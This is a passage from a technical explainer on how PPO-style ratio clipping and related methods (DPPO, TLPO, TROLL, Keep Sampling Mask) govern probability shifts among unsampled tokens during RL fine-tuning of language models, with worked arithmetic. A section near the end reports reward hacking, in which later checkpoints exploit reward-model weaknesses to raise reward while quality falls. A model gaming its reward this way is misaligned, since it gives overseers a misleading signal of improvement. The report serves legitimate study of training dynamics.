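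The division by μ(v) makes the variance far larger when probability moves to a rare token. Suppose one token falls from 0.1 to almost zero, and all of that probability goes to a token that started at 0.000001. The total variation is 0.1, so |r − 1| should average 0.2, which it does as follows (own arithmetic):

| Token drawn | Probability of drawing it | Distance of r from 1 | Contribution to the average |
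|---|---|---|---|
| The token that lost 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The token that gained 0.1 | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Any other token | about 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the expected value comes from a one-in-a-million draw. In nine draws out of ten, the ratio is 1, so nothing seems to have changed. The standard deviation is about 100, or 500 times the expected value, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the expected value would take about 25 million draws from this one prefix. If the same 0.1 of probability had moved to a token that started at 0.3, about 230 draws would be enough.

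The choice of |r − 1| as the estimator causes part of this problem. Total variation also equals the total probability lost by tokens whose probability fell, so the average of max(0, 1 − r) estimates it too. That quantity never exceeds 1, because it is zero for tokens that gained probability. In the rare-token case, it would need about 900 draws (own arithmetic) to reach the same relative precision, far fewer than 25 million but still many more than the one draw PPO usually has.

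Yao and colleagues prefer the sampled-token shift, |π(y) − μ(y)|, partly because it is less noisy than the ratio. It always lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. But its average is Σμ·|π − μ|, which is generally less than the total variation and consistently understates changes that involve unlikely tokens. In the three-token table it averages 0.078, against a total variation of 0.12. In the rare-token case it averages 0.01, a tenth of the total variation (own arithmetic).

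### Averages over many prefixes

A developer can estimate the average of |r − 1| over a whole batch closely from one draw per prefix, because the errors at different prefixes largely cancel. Three of Qi and colleagues' larger experiments use batches of 256 prompts with 16 responses each. If those 4,096 responses had 1,000 tokens each, the batch would contain about four million draws. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per draw, the average would have a standard error of about 0.0001 (own arithmetic).

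PPO's clip does not use such an average, but some other methods combine draws. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large language model trained with GRPO, averages log(μ/π) over all the sampled tokens in a response to estimate the average KL divergence over that response's prefixes. If the average exceeds a threshold and the response has a negative advantage, DeepSeek excludes the response from the clipped part of the objective. DeepSeek reports that this stabilised training in some otherwise unstable settings.

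*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) instead penalises the average of (r − 1)² over the batch, because for small changes the KL divergence is about half the variance of the ratio. The approximation is close in the three-token table, where half the variance is 0.045 and the KL divergence is about 0.049, but very inaccurate in the rare-token case, where half the variance is about 5,000 and the KL divergence averaged under the new policy is only about 1.15 (own arithmetic).

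The same paper plots ratios from training against the old probabilities of the sampled tokens. The ratios cluster tightly around 1 for tokens the model was nearly certain of and spread widely for unlikely ones. The rare-token case is an extreme version of this pattern.

Even an accurate batch average doesn't identify the prefixes where the policy has changed most. If the total variation is 0.5 at one prefix in 500 and zero at the rest, the average is only 0.001. TRPO also limits an average, so it has the same weakness, though its average doesn't depend on which token is drawn at each prefix.

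### Sampling without the tail

Many systems exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes two common methods. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The sampler never draws an excluded token, so repeated draws cannot check one.

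With p = 0.92, top-p sampling keeps A, B and C in the running example. Their combined probability is 0.95, and rescaling raises their individual probabilities to about 0.632, 0.316 and 0.053. If the training software still computes probabilities over the full vocabulary, it gives A a probability of 0.60, so A's ratio is 0.95 before the first gradient step. The ratios for B and C are also 0.95 (own arithmetic).

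In general, each ratio starts at the combined probability of the kept tokens. Where top-k sampling keeps less than 0.8 of the probability, every sampled token starts below the usual clip range, and PPO would zero the gradient for those with a negative advantage even though the model hasn't changed.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* identifies this mismatch as a source of unstable training and describes a remedy called Keep Sampling Mask. The system records which tokens remained available at each position during sampling. In training, it computes the new policy's probabilities over those tokens only. A's new probability becomes π(A) / (π(A) + π(B) + π(C)), and the ratios start at 1 again.

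DeepSeek uses truncated sampling in training because it prevents extremely unlikely tokens from becoming optimisation targets. It reports that combining top-p sampling with the mask preserved language consistency during reinforcement learning, but its description of the technique includes no value for p or numerical comparison.

The mask corrects the ratios but hides any movement of probability to the excluded tokens. Suppose the new policy halves the probabilities of A, B and C and gives the freed 0.475 to one excluded token. A, B and C keep the same shares of their combined probability, so their masked ratios are all still 1, although the total variation distance between the old and new full distributions is 0.475. With sampling from the full distribution and no mask in PPO, A's ratio would be 0.5 (own arithmetic).

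This change would probably not stay hidden for long, because the next time the model sampled from that prefix, top-p would choose its set from the new probabilities and include the token that had gained. The masked objective also has no term for the tokens excluded at this prefix, so it doesn't directly reward raising their probabilities. Those probabilities can still change through the weights that all prefixes share.

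An earlier method, NLPO, restricts the vocabulary with a separate copy of the policy. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), this copy selects a top-p set of tokens at each prefix, and the policy gives all other tokens zero probability. The copy is updated only at intervals, so the permitted set can lag behind the policy during training.

Pruning the tail this way removes little of the freedom that PPO leaves. If the old and new policies in the running example can both use only A, B and C, the average unsampled mass falls from 0.55 to 0.50. With A's ratio held at 1, the largest possible total variation falls from 0.40 to about 0.32 (own arithmetic). The effect is modest, even though 99,997 of the 100,000 tokens are removed, because B, the main alternative to A, remains.

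## How does a gradient step move the tokens that were not sampled?

The upper bounds on total variation assume that the new policy can be any distribution consistent with the sampled token's ratio. A gradient step is more constrained, because it changes the logits in a specific pattern, which determines how probability moves between tokens after softmax. The simplest case is a single prefix whose logits can all change independently. In a real network, the logits at one prefix depend on each other, and updates at other prefixes change them too.

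### One prefix with independent logits

Let the sampler draw token y with advantage Â, and let η be the step size. A gradient step then changes the logit of each token j by

Δz_j = ηÂ(1[j = y] − π_j)

where 1[j = y] is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token. If the advantage is positive, the sampled token's logit rises and every other logit falls in proportion to its token's probability. PPO's gradient also contains the ratio r as a factor, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

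A token can gain probability even though its logit falls, as long as the logit falls by less than the average. To first order, the relative change in a token's probability is its own logit change minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. That average is ηÂ(π_y − Σπ²), so for an unsampled token

Δπ_j / π_j ≈ ηÂ(Σπ² − π_y − π_j)

and for the sampled token the bracket is 1 − 2π_y + Σπ², which is never negative.

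*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) both derive these formulas for an ordinary policy-gradient step without clipping. The second paper studies on-policy distillation, not PPO. In its setup, a student model writes text and learns from a teacher model, and the advantage is the log of the sampled token's probability under the teacher minus the log of its probability under the student.

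Zhang and colleagues call Σπ² − π_y the watershed. When the sampled token is rewarded, unsampled tokens with probabilities below the watershed become more likely, and those above it become less likely. A penalty reverses both directions. Σπ² can't exceed the largest probability in the distribution, so the most likely token is always above the watershed. If another token was sampled, the most likely token's probability falls after a reward and rises after a penalty. If the most likely token was sampled, the watershed is at or below zero, and the probabilities of all other tokens move in the opposite direction to the sampled token's.

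In the running example, Σπ² is about 0.4525. For each token the sampler might draw, the table gives the relative change in every token's probability after a reward. All entries are per unit of ηÂ, and the last two columns give absolute amounts of probability (own arithmetic).

| Sampled token | A | B | C | Other rare tokens | Total variation | Sampled-token shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
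| B | −0.45 | +0.85 | +0.10 | +0.15 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| C | −0.20 | +0.10 | +1.35 | +0.40 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| One rare token | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.40 | +0.45 | 0.09 | under 0.000001 |

If the sampler drew A, the probabilities of the other tokens all move in the same direction, so the sampled-token shift equals the total variation. The shift leaves out about 5% of the total variation if the sampler drew B, over 40% if it drew C, and almost all of it if it drew a rare token.

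Much of this movement in the unsampled tokens does not depend on how good they are. Rewarding C raises the rare tokens by 0.40 per unit because they are unlikely. If the sampler drew many tokens from the same prefix, these side effects would average out. The average change in token j's logit would be ηπ_j(Â_j − Ā), where Â_j is the advantage that token would receive and Ā is the average advantage over all tokens (own arithmetic). Each logit would then rise or fall depending on whether its token's advantage was above or below Ā. But nearly all prefixes in a training batch appear only once, so the averaging has to come from other, similar prefixes.

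### Two steps to the edge of the clip range

Suppose the sampler drew C, and a single step with ηÂ of about 0.136 raises its ratio to 1.2. The step raises C's logit by 0.129, lowers A's by 0.081 and B's by 0.041, and leaves the rare tokens' logits almost unchanged. If the sampler instead drew A and training penalised it, lowering its ratio to 0.8 would take a step with |ηÂ| of about 0.763 (own arithmetic).

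| Token | Old probability | After rewarding C | Ratio | After penalising A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.583 | 0.97 | 0.480 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.304 | 1.01 | 0.409 | 1.36 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.060 | 1.20 | 0.056 | 1.13 |
| All rare tokens | 0.05 | 0.053 | 1.05 | 0.054 | 1.09 |
| Total variation | | 0.017 | | 0.12 | |

Both results are far below their ceilings of 0.95 for C at a ratio of 1.2 and 0.52 for A at a ratio of 0.8. Reaching the second ceiling would require one rare token to become about a million times as likely, but here the rare tokens gain only 9%.

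Penalising A still pushes B's ratio well outside the clip range. B's ratio passes 1.2 when A's has fallen only to about 0.89, and PPO keeps applying the full gradient because it checks only A's ratio. B's ratio ends at 1.36 after one large step, or 1.37 after many small ones. Rewarding A until its ratio reaches 1.2 lowers B's ratio to about 0.66 (own arithmetic).

If the penalised token started with more than half the probability, lowering its probability by 20% must push at least one unsampled token above the range's upper limit of 1.2, however the network distributes the gain. When the penalised token's probability falls from p to 0.8p, the other tokens' combined probability grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2p/(1 − p), which is above 1.2 for any p above 0.5. For a token that started at 0.99, the factor is 20.8 (own arithmetic).

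However, a gradient step on a sampled token that likely hardly changes its probability. Zhang and colleagues show that the sampled token's probability change per unit of ηÂ lies between p(1 − p)² and twice that. At p = 0.99 this is between 0.0001 and 0.0002, around a thousand times less than for A. In distillation runs, they found that unlikely sampled tokens often had large changes in log-probability but small changes in probability, and that the largest changes in probability came from tokens of intermediate probability.

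RRV and colleagues analyse where a penalised token's probability goes when N tokens are about equally likely and share nearly all the probability. If a gradient step penalises one of them, almost all the probability it loses goes to the other N − 1, and each gains about η|Â|/N². The probabilities in the running example are less even, but the result is similar. In a very small step, B receives 89% of what A loses, C receives 7% and all 99,997 rare tokens together receive 5% (own arithmetic, rounded).

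The assumption of equal probabilities affects whether the ratios stay within the clip range. If one of three equally likely tokens falls to 0.8 times its old probability, the other two rise to only 1.1 times theirs (own arithmetic). B's ratio gets so high because A started with twice B's probability.

RRV and colleagues' experiments give only indirect support for the theorem. They first trained Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct on up to 64 of the model's own solutions per question, all different, and then applied GRPO with clip limits of 0.8 and 1.28. With 16 solutions per question, a language model acting as judge found several problem-solving approaches in 17 of 30 answers after GRPO, compared with 7 of 30 before. This increase is what one might expect if penalties move probability to other plausible continuations. But the sample is small, with one answer per problem, and the experiment didn't measure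 token probabilities.

Even in this simplest model, penalizing A changes the proportions among the unsampled tokens. B goes from 6 to 7.3 times as likely as C, whereas the *BandPO* calculation keeps such proportions fixed. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) point out more generally, for whole strings of text, that each unsampled option's logit moves in proportion to its probability, so the ratios between unsampled options change.

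### Penalising an unlikely token

A penalty on one rare token reverses the signs in the table's last row, so A's probability rises and the probabilities of B, C and all the other rare tokens fall. The penalised token has almost no probability to lose, so A's gain comes from the other tokens, about half of it from B (own arithmetic).

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a softmax classifier that penalising an output lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other output. They also describe how likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and how the effect tends to be stronger if the distribution is already concentrated or the penalised output was very unlikely.

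Ren and Sutherland's experiments use supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), not PPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. These often come from a fixed dataset, so the model may give both a very low probability. Ren and Sutherland also tracked responses similar to the preferred or rejected ones. During DPO, none of these became more likely, and even the preferred responses became less likely. They explain this by the squeezing effect, in which the lost probability goes to outputs that were already the most likely.

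PPO samples from the model itself, so it penalises very unlikely tokens less often. Ren and Sutherland give this as a reason why training on the model's own samples works better. In the running example, the rare tokens together account for one draw in twenty, so PPO still penalises them sometimes.

In that case the ratio clip helps, because it switches off the penalised rare token's gradient once the token's ratio falls to 0.8. By then A has risen to about 0.613 and the total variation is about 0.013, which is more than 100,000 times the sampled token's own loss of about one ten-millionth in probability. An absolute limit of 0.2 on the sampled token's change, as in one version of DPPO, could never switch off the gradient, because the token's probability was below 0.2 to begin with. If the penalty continued until the token had a tenth of its old probability, A would have risen above 0.70 (own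 arithmetic, still with independent logits).

### Similar tokens move together

A language model computes the logits for every prefix from the same shared parameters. Its layers turn the prefix into a hidden state h, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and an output matrix holds a vector w_j of the same length for each token j. The logit of token j is the dot product z_j = w_j·h.

A gradient step changes both factors. The change to the output matrix shifts the logits at this prefix in the same pattern as independent logits. The change to the hidden state produces a different pattern. If the earlier layers can move h in any direction equally easily, logit j changes in proportion to

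Â·w_j·(w_y − w̄)

where w̄ is the probability-weighted average of all the output vectors (own arithmetic). Tokens whose vectors resemble the sampled token's therefore tend to move with it, whatever their own probability.

This can redirect a lot of the movement. Suppose A and B are near-synonyms, with output vectors of length 1 and a dot product of 0.9, and all the other vectors have length 1 and are unrelated to these and to each other. Suppose also that only the hidden state changes. Penalising A now lowers B's logit as well. When A's ratio reaches 0.8, the others are as follows (own arithmetic):

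| Token | Ratio with independent logits | Ratio if A and B are near-synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| C | 1.13 | 2.00 |
| Rare tokens | 1.09 | 1.55 |

The total variation is still 0.12, because every other token gains probability in both cases. But C's probability has doubled, and B's ratio is now inside the clip range. Producing this result also takes a step nearly seven times as large, since a change in the hidden state can't easily separate two tokens with similar vectors.

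Real output matrices have many such constraints. The length of the hidden state, D, is much smaller than the vocabulary size, V. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) show that a first-order gradient step can change the logits over all contexts by a matrix of rank at most 2D, whereas the change that would reduce the loss fastest has a rank close to V. Most of the gradient at the logits can't pass through the output matrix to the earlier layers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 base models, they found that 95% to 99% of its norm was lost. What remained had a cosine similarity with the original mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction.

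In Llama-3.1-70B, the surviving gradient still pushed the observed token in the right direction and resembled the original gradient for roughly the five to ten largest entries. A larger share of it went to the long tail, which Godey and Artzi describe as random noise. They measured gradients from ordinary next-token training on web text, not PPO. Something similar probably happens in PPO, because the gradient at a single position has the same form in both, the difference between the model's distribution and one chosen token.

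Noise in the tail would affect the ratios much more than it would affect total variation. If the logits of all the rare tokens in the running example shifted randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of those tokens would leave the clip range, but the total variation would be only about 0.004 (own arithmetic).

### Updates at other prefixes

The weights that produce the logits at one prefix also produce them at every other prefix. Ren and Sutherland describe this with a product of three terms. If a gradient step trains on prefix s′, the log-probabilities at prefix s change by approximately

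Δ log π(· | s) ≈ −η · N(s) · K(s, s′) · G(s′)

G(s′) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the trained prefix. K(s, s′) measures how strongly the logits at the two prefixes depend on the same weights in the same way. N(s) subtracts the probability-weighted average logit change from each token's logit change, as softmax requires. If the logits are independent, K is the identity matrix when the two prefixes are the same and zero otherwise, which recovers the earlier formulas.

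Ren and Sutherland illustrate K with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability it gives "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike. The same step barely affects its predictions for images that look different. Their analysis assumes that these relative influences stay fairly stable during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO, where the effective step size differs from token to token, and defines a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

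In PPO, the change at a prefix is the sum of such products over all positions in the batch. Clipping a token removes only its own position's term. The other terms can still move both the clipped ratio and the probabilities of the unsampled tokens at that prefix.

RRV and colleagues' GRPO runs show how much these other terms can matter. They split each batch of 32 prompts into four mini-batches of eight and make one update with each. At the first update, all the ratios are 1. By the fourth, three updates on other responses have already moved the ratios of the tokens in the last mini-batch, although those tokens haven't contributed any gradient yet. If each token contributes to only one of the four updates, other tokens cause all the ratio movement that the clip acts on. In that case, the two worked steps describe the combined push from many similar prefixes better than they describe the history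 of any one token.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a sampled token's probability moves in the direction of its advantage. With independent logits and a small enough step, it always does. In their distillation runs, it did so only about 50% of the time across several student-teacher pairs. Agreement was close to 100% when they updated the model on a single position, and it fell as they included more positions.

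An agreement rate of about 50% suggests that, for a typical token, the combined push from other positions is much stronger than its own. If that push follows a normal distribution centred on zero, even a rate of 55% would mean it is typically about eight times as strong as the token's own (own arithmetic). Switching off a token's own gradient would then hardly affect how its ratio changes next.

This may overstate the effect for PPO, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. In distillation each token has its own advantage, whereas basic GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so updates from neighbouring positions probably oppose each other less. Distillation can also produce extreme advantages. In one selected batch, a single termination token with an advantage of −22.5 accounted for 32% of the influence between positions, measured over 200 positions. In a GRPO group of 16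 responses, an advantage can't exceed about 3.9 in magnitude (own arithmetic).

Dong and Qin provide some evidence from reinforcement learning itself. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition and compared updates made from the same checkpoint with different batches of eight responses. The updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.31, whereas unrelated directions would give about zero, so different batches moved the model partly in the same direction. These runs used a group-relative advantage, as GRPO does, but mostly without ratios or clipping.

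The optimiser also causes movement. RRV and colleagues and Dong and Qin all use AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients, so a token's earlier gradients still affect the update after clipping sets its current gradient to zero. AdamW also rescales each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. Dong and Qin point out that AdamW's first step after a reset moves every weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. Clipping many tokens can therefore shrink the gradient more than it shrinks the step.

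### Changes in tokens that received no training signal

*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to tokens that an update leaves out. Its method is meant to stop a model from switching to the wrong language, such as writing Ukrainian words in a Korean answer. It finds the first token in the wrong language, takes the N most likely tokens at that position and scores each one. It then applies PPO's clipped objective to all N candidates, whereas ordinary PPO applies it only to the sampled token.

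In one experiment, Choo and colleagues set N to 8 and selected 100 prompts for which exactly three of the eight candidates were in the wrong language. After the update, the average probability fell for those three and for the seven other wrong-language tokens they tracked outside the candidates. They then examined the models from their main experiments, trained with N = 16. Outside the 16 candidates, the total probability of wrong-language tokens fell and that of acceptable tokens rose. They give the sizes of these changes only in graphs.

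In the second result, the two groups of tokens moved in opposite directions, and this difference must come from shared weights. TLPO computes each candidate's advantage by subtracting the probability-weighted average reward from the candidate's reward and multiplying the result by the candidate's probability, so the advantages at each position add up to zero. If the logits were independent, a first step would therefore leave every logit outside the candidate set unchanged. Softmax would then multiply all of those tokens' probabilities by the same factor (own arithmetic), so they would all rise or all fall. Choo and colleagues suspect that parts of the model are specific to one language, so that suppressing some of that language's tokens weakens the rest.

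Shared weights can thus spread a correction to tokens that nobody scored, and in this case the result was what the developers wanted. Zhang and colleagues describe a case with a worse outcome. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher, Qwen3-8B, used different tokens to end a response. Training penalised the student's end token, but the teacher's had so little probability under the student that it was almost never sampled. An unsampled token gains only in proportion to the probability it already has, so the probability went instead to tokens that continued the text. Responses grew longer and became repetitive, even though the two models' distributions still overlapped heavily at the prefixes the student visited. The problem disappeared when Zhang and colleagues gave both models the same end token, and also when they masked the gradient at end tokens.

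## What happens in training when more of the vocabulary is checked?

If undetected changes in the probabilities of unsampled tokens harm training, a method that checks more of the vocabulary should train better than one that checks only the sampled token. Qi and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared two versions of DPPO, their alternative to PPO. One version uses only the sampled token's probability, and the other also uses the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

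### A mask that tests a divergence

Like PPO, DPPO multiplies each sampled token's term r·Â by a mask of 0 or 1. The mask is 0 in two cases and 1 otherwise:

- Â > 0, r > 1 and D > δ
- Â < 0, r < 1 and D > δ

D measures the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions at that prefix, and δ is a threshold. Replacing D with |r − 1| gives PPO's clip.

The divergence determines only whether the policy has moved too far, while the direction still depends on the sampled token's ratio, r. Suppose the sampler drew A, its advantage is positive, and the new policy swaps the probabilities of B and C while A stays at 0.60. The total variation is 0.25, above the threshold of 0.2 that most of Qi and colleagues' larger runs use, but r is 1, so the mask stays at 1. Even a mask of 0 removes only the sampled token's gradient, and updates at other prefixes can still move the whole distribution.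 DPPO would therefore not confine the policy to a trust region even if it computed total variation exactly.

It doesn't compute it exactly, because storing the full distributions takes too much memory. The Binary version treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. Its total variation, Binary-TV, is the sampled-token shift |π(y) − μ(y)|. Its KL divergence is

μ(y)·log(μ(y)/π(y)) + (1 − μ(y))·log((1 − μ(y))/(1 − π(y)))

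The Top-K version keeps separate probabilities for the K tokens most likely under the behaviour policy, and for the sampled token if it isn't among them. It pools the rest of the vocabulary into one outcome called "other".

### Pooling can hide movement but can't create it

Both versions add up the probabilities of some tokens before comparing old with new. For any group G of pooled tokens, the triangle inequality gives

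|Σ_{v∈G} (π(v) − μ(v))| ≤ Σ_{v∈G} |π(v) − μ(v)|

The absolute change in a group's total probability is at most the sum of the absolute changes in its tokens' probabilities. Adding this inequality over all groups and halving both sides shows that the pooled total variation never exceeds the full one. The two are equal if no group contains tokens whose probabilities move in opposite directions.

Top-K's groups subdivide Binary's, so the same argument gives Binary-TV ≤ Top-K TV ≤ full total variation. If either approximation is above δ, the policy must have moved by more than δ at that prefix, but the full total variation may still be above δ even if both approximations are below it.

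The table shows the three measures for four changes to the running example, with A as the sampled token and K = 20. The top 20 tokens are A, B, C and 17 of the rare tokens (own arithmetic).

| Change | Binary-TV | Top-20 TV | Full total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falls to 0.48 and all others scale up equally | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B and C swap | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One pooled rare token takes the probability of all the others in the pool | 0 | 0 | almost 0.05 |
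| A falls to 0.48 and one pooled rare token takes everything else | 0.12 | 0.47 | almost 0.52 |

Qi and colleagues prove that the gap between pooled and full total variation is at most half the sum of the pool's old and new probabilities. In the last row, the pool's probability goes from 0.05 to 0.52, so their limit is 0.285, while the true gap is 0.05. The tighter limit derived earlier for all the unsampled tokens also applies to a smaller pool, so the gap is at most the smaller of the pool's old and new probabilities, which is 0.05 here (own arithmetic).

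Pooling also gives a lower bound on KL divergence, by the log-sum inequality, but the pooled probability doesn't limit how far the full divergence can exceed that bound. In the earlier case, where nearly all of B's 0.30 moves to C and B's probability falls to one in a million, the full KL divergence is about 3.7, but Binary-KL is 0 if the sampler drew A.

### Twenty tokens compared with one

Qi and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using about 13,000 mathematics problems. They chose K = 20 because vLLM, the software that generated the responses, returns probabilities for at most 20 candidate tokens at each position. Both versions used thresholds of 0.2 for total variation and 0.05 for KL divergence.

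On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, Top-20 and Binary performed similarly throughout training. Both clearly beat the two baselines, GRPO with an upper clip limit of 1.27 and CISPO, which never switches off a token's gradient.

For any given pair of policies and the same threshold, Top-20 masks every token that Binary masks, and possibly others. The extra masking brought no significant gain.

One possible reason is that the two measures rarely fell on different sides of the threshold. The steps with independent logits make this plausible. When the sampled token was likely, its own shift accounted for nearly all of the total variation, and when it was rare, the total variation was small. But shared weights can break that pattern. Another possible reason is that the two masks disagreed fairly often without much effect on the score, since a mask removes only one token's own gradient. Qi and colleagues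 compare training curves, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

The result also comes from one model, one dataset and one threshold for each divergence. They measured an average tail of 0.6% in an RLHF run, which would put the average gap between Top-20 and full total variation at 0.006 or less (own arithmetic). But Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base may have a heavier tail than the instruction-tuned model in that run. The test is good evidence that adding 20 tokens to this particular mask wasn't worth the trouble in this setting, but much weaker evidence that little probability moved among the unsampled tokens.

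Measuring that movement would require logging total variation (TV) over the full vocabulary alongside the sampled-token shift. For their five larger experiments, Qi and colleagues plot the average shift, reward, accuracy, response length and entropy, but not full-vocabulary TV. The Top-20 runs could have given a lower limit on redistribution, because they already needed the old and new probabilities of at least 20 tokens at every position. That limit is Top-20 TV minus the sampled-token shift (own arithmetic).

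### The gain over ratio clipping

Binary's advantage over GRPO can't come from checking more of the vocabulary, because Binary uses the same two numbers as PPO's ratio, μ(y) and π(y), and combines them differently.

Another experiment suggests that the gain comes from relaxing the clip on low-probability tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO but removed the clip for sampled tokens whose old probability was below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.1, training was substantially faster than with ordinary clipping. Most of the tokens that ordinary clipping had excluded from the update had probabilities below about 0.15.

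Removing the clip for these tokens barely loosens control over the rest of the distribution, because the clip already allowed a total variation above 0.92 for tokens this unlikely.

Which clipping limit they removed also mattered, and removing both worked best. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly improved efficiency. Removing only the lower limit improved performance quickly at first, but performance then dropped as entropy collapsed.

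Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often after 50 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base. The lists include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which they consider important for reasoning. The lists also include "the" and the comma, which is expected when tokens are ranked by how often they were clipped.

DPPO with Binary-TV did about equally well with thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20, while GRPO's results varied more with the upper clip limit. In smaller tests on a Llama-based model and on puzzle tasks, DPPO beat ratio clipping in most settings.

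### Which updates made training collapse?

Qi and colleagues ran a separate experiment to find which updates destabilise training. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% training accuracy. In each round, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 problems, then took four gradient steps.

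Methods with no mask collapsed, even though learning rates were very low. So did MiniRL, which clips ratios but measures them against probabilities that the training software recomputes with the old weights. In the failed runs, the mismatch between the generating and training software's probabilities grew until performance broke down. DPPO measured change from the probabilities used for sampling, and its runs stayed stable. When Qi and colleagues switched its KL version to the recomputed probabilities, it collapsed too.

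They then took the unmasked method and added the smallest mask that would stabilise it. The mask blocked a token only if its advantage was negative and its probability had fallen by at least a threshold:

| Threshold for the fall | Measured from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Sampling probabilities | Stable |
| 0.8 | Sampling probabilities | Eventual collapse |
| 0.5 | Recomputed probabilities | Eventual collapse |

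Updates in which a token's probability fell by more than 0.5 made up at most 0.5% of the total. When their share rose, the reward curve became more erratic. Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalising a token the model considers probable may damage what it has learned.

PPO's own clip would also block these updates if it used the sampling probabilities. A token whose probability falls by at least 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, because its probability can't have started above 1, and that is far below the usual limit of 0.8 (own arithmetic). Qi and colleagues don't list GRPO, which clipped against the sampling probabilities, among the methods that collapsed in this experiment. The experiment therefore strongly supports having some check and measuring change from the sampling policy, but it doesn't show that PPO's ratio is too weak to prevent collapse.

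The mask depends only on the sampled token, but any probability that token loses goes to unsampled ones. If a token falls from 0.95 to 0.45, the others rise from 0.05 to 0.55 in total, and at least one of them becomes 11 or more times as likely. The total variation at that prefix is then between 0.50 and 0.55, so the sampled token's fall accounts for nearly all of it. For a fall from 0.60 to 0.10, the total variation could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90 (own arithmetic). The experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from the sampled token's loss or from the other tokens' gains.

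The 0.5 mask result offers indirect evidence about hidden redistribution. The mask restricted only one kind of movement, so it still allowed large movements among unsampled tokens when the sampled token's probability hardly changed. If such movements had been common and destructive by themselves, the mask probably wouldn't have stabilised training. This evidence comes from a 1.5B model trained on problems it could already solve, and a larger model learning harder tasks might behave differently.

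### Higher reward and reward hacking

DPPO also raised reward faster than GRPO when the reward came from a model trained on human preferences. Qi and colleagues tested the Binary-TV version on Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using different preference datasets but the same reward model. It reached a higher final reward than GRPO with both models.

A further Qwen3-4B run was evaluated with AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare a system's answers with a reference model's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

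| Model | Reward at step 150 | Reward at step 450 | Length-controlled win rate at step 150 | Raw win rate at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 59.39% | 69.38% |
| GRPO | 36.70 | 45.24 | 77.05% | 72.20% |
| DPPO | 51.32 | 70.27 | 80.90% | 79.93% |

Later checkpoints earned more reward but did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model had learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Limiting how much the model changes per batch doesn't prevent this, because each new batch comes from a model that has already changed. They chose step 150 because later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval. Since they also used AlpacaEval to evaluate the chosen checkpoint, its win rates may be somewhat inflated.

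### Projecting the whole distribution

TROLL, the method from Becker and colleagues, covers more of the vocabulary than DPPO and also acts on it differently. If the new distribution π at a prefix has moved too far from μ, TROLL replaces it in the objective with the closest distribution π̂ that satisfies a limit:

minimise KL(π̂ ‖ π) subject to KL(π̂ ‖ μ) ≤ ε

The default ε is 0.05. Here, KL(π̂ ‖ μ) is the average of log(π̂/μ) under π̂, the reverse of the direction used so far. The solution is a weighted geometric average of the old and new distributions,

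π̂(v) ∝ μ(v)^(η/(η+1)) · π(v)^(1/(η+1))

where a one-dimensional search finds the η that just meets the limit. If π already satisfies the limit, TROLL leaves it unchanged.

The swap of B and C shows what this does. PPO's ratio for A is 1, so the clip does nothing, but KL(π ‖ μ) is about 0.45, nine times the limit. The projection goes about a third of the way from the old distribution to the new one on a logarithmic scale (own arithmetic):

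| Token | Old probability | New probability | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| All rare tokens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

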